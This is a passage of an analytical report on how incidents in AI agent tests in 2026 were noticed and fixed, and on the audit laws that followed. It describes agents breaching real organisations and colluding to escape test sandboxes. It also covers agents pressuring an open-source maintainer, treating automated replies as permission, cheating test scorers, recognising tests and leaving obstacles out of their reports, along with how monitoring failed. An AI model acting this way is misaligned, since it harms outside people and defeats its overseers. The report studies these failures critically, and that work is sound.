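A repair time for only one of more than 15 weaknesses is limited evidence, especially when a company chose which one to publish. Any comparison also needs to treat weaknesses found before release separately, because a company could reasonably take three weeks to fix a flaw in a prototype and still finish before any customers are exposed to it.

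### Patches, settings and retraining

The corrections in the table are of different kinds, and an average repair time that mixed them would mean little.

A *patch to a safeguard* changes the software around the model, such as a filter that reads requests and answers. A patch can take a day, as with ChatGPT Agent, or longer if the filter is a small AI model that needs more training. An attacker may get past the patch by slightly changing the original attack. Anthropic gave this as its reason for redesigning its safeguards instead of patching only the attack that testers had shown it. A patch also protects only versions of the model that run with the safeguard switched on.

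A *change to a deployment setting* limits what the model can reach or who can use it, for instance by cutting off its internet access. An operator can often make the change in minutes, so it works well as an interim measure. It lasts until somebody reverses it, and it usually makes the model less useful.

*Retraining* changes the model itself. It is the slowest of the three, since the developer has to prepare the training, run it and test the result for new faults. If it works, the correction applies wherever the model is used, including in tests where the filters are off. But retraining may only make the behaviour rarer, and the behaviour can return in the next version.

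### Agents that left a test in July 2026

AISI found a fault of the third kind by accident. In July 2026 it ran 122 tests in which AI agents, based on seven models, tried to break into a simulated computer network. To see what the models could do, it had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the tests, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

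Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The difference between the models is less certain than it looks because the runs weren't independent: one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents picked up.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | The unsanctioned actions begin |
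| 28 July | AISI's security monitoring flags unusual data transfers, and AISI stops all the runs within about an hour |
| 3 August | AISI tells OpenAI |
| 4 August | AISI and OpenAI publish accounts |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes changes it has made over the past month |
| 23 October | AISI reports better isolation and monitoring of its tests, and publishes experiments on why Mythos 5 did it |

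AISI itself found that its test environment was loosely controlled. Outsiders found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were willing to go after real people.

AISI dealt with its own problem quickly. It stopped the runs as an interim measure and made lasting changes within 87 days, counting to the follow-up in which AISI (2026) described extensive work on its security. Those changes seem to have held only in part. AISI kept the internet off when it tested two newer OpenAI models in December. In August it had also promised to check more carefully that tests were set up correctly, after wrongly worded instructions made some of the July tasks look impossible. But Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that another setup error in the December test gave both models more access inside the simulated network than AISI had intended.

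The developers' responses are harder to trace. OpenAI (2026) promised to review, "in the coming weeks", how it agrees the scope, internet access and monitoring of outside tests, but named no change to GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is a single response to the AISI incident and three earlier ones from another tester's misconfigured environment.

AISI's experiments suggest that the underlying tendency is common. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the July test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar but weaker results. The experiments were meant to explain the July behaviour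 rather than test a correction, so they don't show that Anthropic had tried to correct the model and failed.

AISI contained the problem it found itself in an hour by switching machines off. The developers had to deal with a trained tendency, and nobody has published a date on which either model stopped behaving this way. Because the two sources found problems that needed different kinds of fix, the selection effect alone could explain the whole gap. This case therefore does not show that organisations fix self-found problems faster.

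### GPT-6 Astra, September to November 2026

AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, this time entirely inside a simulation and again with the filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on software outside the test's scope, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI reworded the instructions to state the limits explicitly.

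Astra often requested permission first. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as permission, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

Astra did better in other tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation that produced 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That made Astra look about twice as safe as Sol, whereas AISI's test made it look more than four times as dangerous. Both results could be right, because AISI chose conditions likely to bring the behaviour out. A developer that relied only on tests like the simulation might not have known that it had anything to fix.

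OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stronger protections against harmful cyber activity by the model, and AISI agreed that OpenAI's standard safeguards should block what it had seen. Six days later OpenAI corrected its description of the model but did not change the model itself. The revised *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports OpenAI's safety tests, says that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

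In late September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). AISI had measured the same general weakness. But AISI's results and OpenAI's decision became public within days of each other, and OpenAI had also had its own breaches that summer, so the decision can't be attributed to the outside test. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access, which changed the setting in which they were trained.

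GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI's own results give little reason to think it fixed the tendency. If it had, 75 days would be a rough upper limit on the time to fix, counting from the first model's release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It was also easier to talk into carrying out forbidden requests, and OpenAI adjusted its refusals to compensate. thezvi thinks similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground, since the tests become less trustworthy as models improve. AISI doesn't appear to have published a repeat of its September test on the new model.

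### Checking that a tendency has gone

When a model attacks in only some runs, it takes many tests to confirm that it has been fixed, whereas a mechanic can check a replaced valve by seeing whether it opens.

If retraining cuts the share of runs with an attack from 29% to 5%, a tester who then does 20 runs has a 36% chance of seeing no attacks (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36) and might report that the problem has gone. The tester would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The fix for the flaws in ChatGPT Agent would have been much easier to check, because CAISI's attack had worked about half the time. If the fix had done nothing, the chance of ten attempts in a row failing would be only about 1 in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰).

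Repeating a test more times doesn't help if the model behaves better because it recognises the test. AISI named this as the main limitation of its Astra results, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor had. If a model attacks less often on a retest, it may have improved, or it may have become better at spotting simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a simulation is much weaker evidence that the problem has been fixed.

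Outside testers also need access to the models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources, says Anthropic declined to give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. Mythos 5.1 is the successor to the model that caused most of the trouble in July, and AISI therefore couldn't check in advance whether it had the same fault. Anthropic did sign an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate its three earlier incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. Retesting a corrected model would be a separate job.

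### Reporting flaws without an invitation

Unlike CAISI and AISI, most people who find a fault in an AI model have no special access or regular contact with the company's engineers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three changes to help them. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules when looking for them. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and legally protect people who test in good faith. A shared system would pass each report to everyone it affects.

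These proposals should shorten the time between finding a fault and starting to fix it. A developer can reproduce a fault sooner if the report gives the model version and the steps that led to it, and a researcher who doesn't fear a lawsuit has less reason to delay reporting it. The proposals would do less to speed up the repair itself, particularly if it requires retraining the model.

Software companies often publish targets for handling reports. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of security vulnerabilities within three business days, but this target covers only the reply, and OpenAI directs AI safety issues to separate channels. Project Zero's 90-day deadline would also be awkward to apply to behaviour a model learned in training. A developer could meet the deadline by adding a filter in the first week, and the outside tester would then have to decide whether that counts as a fix when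 the model still misbehaves with the filter off.

A public record of AI flaws would have to date the filter and the retraining separately, and show how often the fault appeared before and after each, to be useful for comparing repair times. It would also have to cover several developers. AISI's July findings concerned two companies' models, but its later experiments produced similar behaviour in models from other providers. Without a shared system like the one Longpre and colleagues propose, those developers might learn of the fault only by reading about it, and the time to fix would start on a different day for each.

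## AI agent incidents of 2026: who noticed and how long the response took

When agents left AISI's test in July 2026, it was one of a series of similar incidents. Between April and July, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing got into the systems of at least five outside organisations, and some of these breaches stayed hidden for two or three months. Many of the dates are public because the companies have published timelines and the Australian parliament has released official emails.

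The largest incident involved Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately began exchanging messages, reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass the test. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release led the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

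In June, another OpenAI agent, which had been researching medical spending, got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthropic's three breaches happened in tests it ran with a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test machines connected to the internet.

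Much less is public about the incidents at Meta and Google. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta disclosed that its models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A Ukrainian news item, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a test in May.

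The last two rows of the table list problems that OpenAI itself found in September. "Unknown" means that no date or result appears to be public.

| Event | First noticed by | Developer aware | Containment | Affected party told | Public disclosure | Lasting correction | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 13 July by Hugging Face; 19–29 July by OpenAI | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face's flaw: by 16 July. Agents' behaviour: unknown | Of the agents' behaviour: 26 August. Of the fixes: unknown |
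| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI | By 12 August | Unknown | 10 September | Late September | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April | Anthropic | 24 July | 23 July | 27 July, but one not yet reached by 30 July | 30 July | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google model breaches three companies, May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By late September | Unknown | Unknown |
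| Meta models breach real systems, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 26 August | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI detects a problem in its own work, September | OpenAI | September | Pause in training its most capable models | Unknown | September | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra does badly in OpenAI's tests, September | OpenAI | By late September | Release cancelled | No outside party known | Late September | Unknown | Unknown |

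### The warnings OpenAI had before the attack

The table gives 20 July as the date OpenAI became aware because the company connected its agents to the attack that day. But people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem almost eight weeks earlier. The company's technical report of 26 August lists several signals (all times are UTC).

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Staff saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
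| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Responders traced it to the hacking test and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and tightened access by 6 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raised another alert | OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37 |

Staff and monitoring tools found the problem in May and June, but OpenAI made its first repairs only after the service crashed. By the definitions used here, the problem got a much faster response when it was self-revealed than when it was self-found. But by 5 July, responders also had evidence that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service, which was more alarming and harder to ignore than an agent leaving messages.

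The July repair lasted less than 47 hours. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 on 6 July, and agents used it to reach the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but the agents found another. Some of its models had behaved similarly in training, where they learned to probe their surroundings when their assigned tools did not work. A record that counted 6 July as the fix would show that OpenAI corrected the problem in about a day, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

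On 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool. Under a new rule, responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If they had followed that rule on 19 July and the shutdown had worked immediately, the tests would have stopped more than two hours before the agents began reading the secrets.

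It is less clear that the rule would have helped on 27 June. The responders correctly traced the activity to the test but didn't think it was dangerous enough to stop. Faster alerts would not have changed that judgement. A rule that makes pausing the default might have, depending on how severe the responders thought the alert was.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) stated that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not mention the signals of May and June. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, called the announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

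OpenAI's claim that it discovered the incident internally is only partly right. Its own monitoring raised the 19 July alert, but Hugging Face had already found and stopped the intrusion, without knowing whose agents were responsible, and had published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days before the alert. According to Dubach, a blogger, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. After its alert, OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to confirm the connection, because Hugging Face had already replaced some of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found.

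### Breaches found in old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar breaches. On 23 July, two days later, it began reviewing 141,006 test runs and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything.

In one of the incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to an outside software registry, which automatically removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had run the program. Anthropic did not learn about the upload until its review, so the registry's quick removal contained part of the damage but did not prompt any correction to the model or the test.

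OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a similar way, while reviewing past activity after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates from documents released in Australia. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

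At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but conceded that it is better to inform people early with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might have gone unnoticed without OpenAI's email. Jo Briskey, who chairs the committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

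Both sets of breaches count as self-found, although the companies might not have looked for them without the news from Hugging Face. The label leaves out this outside influence, as it would if a nuclear plant found a fault while preparing for an announced inspection.

### What the intervals can support

| Case | From the breach to the developer's awareness | From awareness to telling the affected party | From awareness to the developer's public disclosure |
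|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days from the start of the attack | Same day | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | At most 55 days | At least 29 days | About 6 weeks, by the government |
| Anthropic, earliest breach | 85 to 114 days | 3 days | 6 days |

The problem found by outsiders had the shortest response times, but it is a single case and was also the most serious attack. Hugging Face had already published its account when OpenAI made the connection, so OpenAI had little to gain from waiting.

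The other two cases are more informative. Both companies found their breaches by reviewing their own records, yet Anthropic told the affected organisations after three days and OpenAI took at least 29. Who found the problem can't explain a difference of that size. The amount of work may explain some of it, since OpenAI was searching billions of runs and has now told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. But it could have sent the Australians a short warning before it finished.

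OpenAI seems to have become quicker since then. Kwon told the hearing that the company had alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The report doesn't specify whether the 48 hours started with the hack or with OpenAI's discovery of it. The alert came less than two weeks after the Medicare breach became public, so the improvement may be due more to outside pressure than to a better internal process.

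These intervals measure only how long it took to notice and report the incidents, because neither company has published a date for fixing the models' behaviour. A survival analysis would count every case as still open, so an analyst couldn't estimate a median time to fix for either source.

Hugging Face's repair of its own systems is the only lasting fix with a rough date. By the time the company published, five days after the attack began, it had closed the flaws that let the agents in. It was repairing ordinary software, so its fix is a poor comparison for OpenAI or Anthropic.

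The sample also omits breaches that nobody has found or published. OpenAI's review of its agents' testing goes back only to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), and few of the 100 or more organisations it warned have been named. Affected organisations can't be relied on to detect the missing breaches. Hugging Face noticed its breach, but Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached did not.

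### Pauses and corrections

A developer can stop a test on the day it learns of a problem, as Anthropic did on 23 July, but the danger returns when the test restarts if nothing else has changed. OpenAI resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and its agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

OpenAI's later response was much broader. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July and shut down a remaining version from the same family four days later. It also paused one stage of training for its newest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems' security, and it moved staff to safety work.

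Anthropic had restarted both its internal and external hacking tests by 31 August, so the pause in testing lasted at most 39 days. It had also paused its riskier training environments, which are sets of tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards, for several weeks. Most had resumed by 31 August, but some were still paused pending a manual review and others pending better monitoring software.

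In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month after finding for itself that it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and returned each to use only after someone had fixed it. But the repair was imperfect, because Anthropic later discovered that some reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, leaving faulty environments in use for longer.

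Some work done before the incidents can look like a response to them. Anthropic says its transfer of 150 product engineers to security was part of a security drive that began in early April, before it knew about the breaches. Most teams had met the criteria for returning to their old work by early summer. But ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the transfer as news from the post of 31 August.

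OpenAI also detected the problem itself before it paused training in September. It cut off its models' internet access before resuming, which made it harder for an agent to do damage but didn't necessarily make an agent less likely to try.

Cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra kept the public from using a model that did not stay within its permissions reliably enough. Cancelling a release does less to prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the main attacker was a model that OpenAI was using only internally. The cancellation also did not fix the weakness, since OpenAI's results for the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, give little sign that it had gone.

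### What the companies promised and what they finished

In August both companies published lists of changes, but many of the changes were unfinished. The "Changes made" section of OpenAI's technical report includes several tools that the company "is developing".

| Measure | What it changes | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: monitor the written reasoning of its most capable models during training and tests | The surroundings | Required by 26 August |
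| OpenAI: a tool to halt a whole type of test at once | The surroundings | In development on 26 August |
| OpenAI: teach models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible | The model | In progress on 26 August |
| OpenAI: clearer rules on when staff must escalate a warning | The organisation | In progress on 26 August |
| Anthropic: software that blocks escape attempts in tests and alerts a person | The surroundings | Running by 31 August |
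| Anthropic: repair misconfigured internal test environments | The surroundings | In progress on 31 August |
| Anthropic: isolation, scope and monitoring practices for outside testers | The surroundings | In use by 31 August |

The measures that the companies reported as finished or in use mostly limit what a model can do. Those meant to change how it behaves were still in progress, so safety depended on the new controls in the meantime. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, it made that estimate after adjusting the monitoring to recognise the behaviour in this incident, so the monitoring may do less well on new behaviour.

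In October, Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, but this is the company's own account. As of December, no outside body appears to have confirmed that any of the measures in the table was complete and working. The closest thing to an outside check was the involvement of JFrog, which makes the internal service that the agents had misused. OpenAI reports working with JFrog to reproduce the service's flaws and validate the patches.

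OpenAI kept one promise that outsiders could easily check. After AI executives demanded more details of the Hugging Face attack, the company promised them a technical report once its review was finished (Fortune, 2026). It published the report 36 days after its first disclosure. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had also asked for the details, along with $100 million worth of computing power to build defences. Whether he got the computing power is not public.

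### Disagreements about the cause

A fix will only last if the company has correctly identified the cause, and both developers revised their explanations within weeks.

On 30 July Anthropic considered its breaches closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It had told the models that they had no internet access, so they had some reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. A month later it gave more weight to the models' behaviour, because they had explained away evidence that the targets were real and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The operational failure calls for better-configured tests, which a company can arrange in weeks, while correcting the models' behaviour requires changes in training.

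To investigate the second explanation, Anthropic trained a model on 80 faulty environments. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test and attack other systems, and none of several ordinary Anthropic models misbehaved as much. The experiment supports the idea that faulty training environments can cause this behaviour, but it doesn't show that repairing them has made Mythos 5 safe.

OpenAI first said that its agents wanted the answers to the test. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, reached a different conclusion in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in the same report that the agents had a general way to cheat within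 four hours. They carried on because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got their answers.

OpenAI's August account is largely consistent with this. Most of the agents already had the answers, so hiding them better would not have prevented the attack. Removing impossible tasks might have helped more. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each task can be solved before they begin.

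### What the outside investigators checked

METR and Redwood did not verify OpenAI's fixes. Their three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, but the agreed scope excluded the company's planned fixes and its own investigation. OpenAI had also set the review period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out what staff had seen in late May. The missed alert of 27 June fell within that period, but almost all the transcripts reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

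OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators said they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. They said this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

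METR has since called for independent investigations that go further and trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. According to The Decoder, these would also examine whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably deal with the causes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing a narrower one first so that others can learn the basic facts sooner.

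## What audit rules for AI developers say about fixing findings

OpenAI could keep its planned fixes out of METR and Redwood's investigation because the investigation took place by agreement. A new Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will have a legal right to the materials it needs, but the law sets no deadline for the developer to fix what the auditor finds. The other American laws on the most capable models set no such deadline either, and neither does the accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026.

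### Where the rules stood in December 2026

| Instrument | Status | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | First duties start on 1 January 2027 | Required every year from 2028 |
| California's SB 813 | State agency must write the rules by 1 January 2028 | Optional |
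| California's AB 1405 | Auditors must register from 1 January 2029 | Regulates the auditors only |
| EU AI Act | European Commission can enforce its rules on general-purpose models | The Commission can evaluate a model itself |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Promised, but voluntary |

The Illinois act starts in stages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must register with the state and protect whistleblowers from 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. This would explain why Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says the act takes effect in 2027, while Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine also argues that the Illinois, California and New York laws are similar enough to form a national standard in practice, because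 developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states.

California first passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. In September 2026 the state added two laws about auditors. One of them, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" but expressly does not require any developer to hire one. The bill's sponsor said California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

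SB 813 gives companies one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an approved standard counts as relevant, but not conclusive, evidence. It counts whether or not the company fixed what the auditor found, although a claimant's lawyer would surely raise any problems left unfixed.

### What the Illinois act requires after an audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits only of developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Like California, Illinois makes these developers publish a safety framework. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and met the act's other transparency duties, so the auditor is mostly judging the company against commitments it wrote itself.

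The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material deviations, the reasons for them, and any recommendations for improving the developer's policies and processes for compliance. The developer doesn't have to accept the recommendations, reply to them or set a date for carrying them out. The following year's auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer acted on them.

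A repair can still become a legal duty indirectly, because the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. If a developer commits in its framework to closing serious monitoring gaps within 30 days, the attorney general could sue if it misses that deadline. A commitment only to respond in proportion to the risk leaves little to enforce, so developers have a reason to leave dates out. They can also change the framework later, as long as they publish the new version and a justification for any material change within 30 days.

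The fines are small relative to developers' revenue, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer at the $500 million revenue threshold earns $1 million in less than 18 hours, and most developers that the audits cover will earn more than the threshold. The act also has a daily penalty of $1,000, but it applies to a missing or false registration statement, whereas OSHA's daily penalty applied to overdue corrections.

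The act sets clearer follow-up rules for some problems that employees report than for those that auditors find. Large developers must have a channel through which staff who manage safety incidents can anonymously report a serious danger or a violation. The developer must then update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and what the company has done, whereas an auditor who finds the same problem has no right to an update. Directors and officers normally see the employees' reports and the company's responses every quarter.

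### Deadlines for reports and for repairs

The short deadlines in these laws are for reporting incidents. In Illinois, a developer must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York also allows 72 hours, and California allows 15 days, or 24 hours when lives are in danger. A company can meet the Illinois deadline by reporting on time, even if it takes much longer to correct the fault.

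Most faults will never trigger this deadline. The Illinois definition covers deaths and injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July might have met this last criterion, but the one that entered Australia's Medicare portal probably would not have.

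The required report must give only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description. It need not include who first noticed the problem, any interim measure or the date of a correction. The state will publish anonymised totals every year from 2029, but unless officials ask for more than the act requires, those totals won't show whether developers fix problems found by outsiders sooner than those they find themselves. Adding three date fields and a "first noticed by" field to the reporting form would take little work.

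The European Union has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or use outside experts. It can then ask the provider to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. Restricting a model could serve as an interim measure. But the Act sets no standard deadline for corrections, so the deadline would depend on the Commission's request.

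The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models gives companies 2 to 15 days to first report a serious incident, depending on the harm. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved, so a company that takes two years to resolve an incident can still submit its final report on time, though it should send updates in the meantime.

### The White House accord and California's auditor law

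The accord is more explicit about repairs than the state laws. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed that companies should have controls that ensure problems are "promptly identified and resolved". An internal team checks the controls and makes sure any problems get fixed. An outside auditor or evaluator tests whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and must also ensure that problems are fixed. The longest extracts from the accord are in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), published by The Western Journal, a partisan outlet, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the same terms.

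The US AI accord is as vague about timing as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule on spent fuel storage, but the commission can enforce its rule. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method. Two signatories could therefore test very different things and both keep their promise.

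California's AB 1405 has more detail on what an auditor's report must contain. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must disclose important gaps in the evidence it saw and, where appropriate, describe measures that would reasonably address each deficiency. The company receives the report but has no duty under this law to act on it.

| | Illinois act | California's AB 1405 | White House accord |
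|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks for problems | An outside auditor, every year | A registered auditor, when a company hires one | An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator |
| Who receives the findings | The developer, with a redacted copy for the state | The company | A committee of the company's board |
| Deadline for the repair | None | None | None beyond "promptly" |
| Interim measures | Not required | Not required | Not required |
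| Who checks the repair | Nobody specified | Nobody specified | The internal team and the board committee |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | Nothing required | Nothing required |
| Credit for self-reporting | None | None | None |

Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document in place of its own rules if the federal requirements for audits and incident reports are at least roughly equivalent. The accord would probably not qualify, because none of its four layers requires companies to report incidents. The signatories accept that it may one day make sense for Congress or an agency to turn the accord into a rule. That rule could then replace the Illinois audits for companies that chose to follow it.

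### One monitoring gap under two of the regimes

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that software will check every session of its AI agent for signs of hacking, but the software stops checking each session after six hours. The developer has signed the accord and is subject to the Illinois act.

| Date | What happens | Illinois act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2028 | An engineer notices the gap | No duty to tell the state | The internal team should see that someone fixes it |
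| 1 June 2028 | The outside auditor finds the same gap | The auditor prepares its report | The auditor can tell the board committee |
| 1 July 2028 | The auditor delivers its report | The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy | The committee should ensure a repair |
| No set date | Engineers extend the monitoring | No deadline | No deadline |
| July 2029 | The next audit report arrives | The auditor may check the repair | No set interval between audits |

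Under either regime, the developer could limit sessions to six hours on 1 February as an interim measure, but it wouldn't have to. The gap isn't a critical safety incident, so the 72-hour deadline doesn't apply. Large developers must also send Illinois summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, usually every three months, but these cover only the developers' internal use of models, so they wouldn't include a gap in a product that customers use.

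If engineers close the gap on 1 September, the repair will have taken 92 days from the auditor's discovery and 213 from the engineer's. The published report would probably present it as the auditor's finding, although the developer's own engineer found it first. People outside the developer might never learn the September date. An auditor who returned in mid-2029 could confirm that the monitoring now worked, but would not have to establish when the developer fixed it. The IAEA's return visits to nuclear plants have the same weakness.

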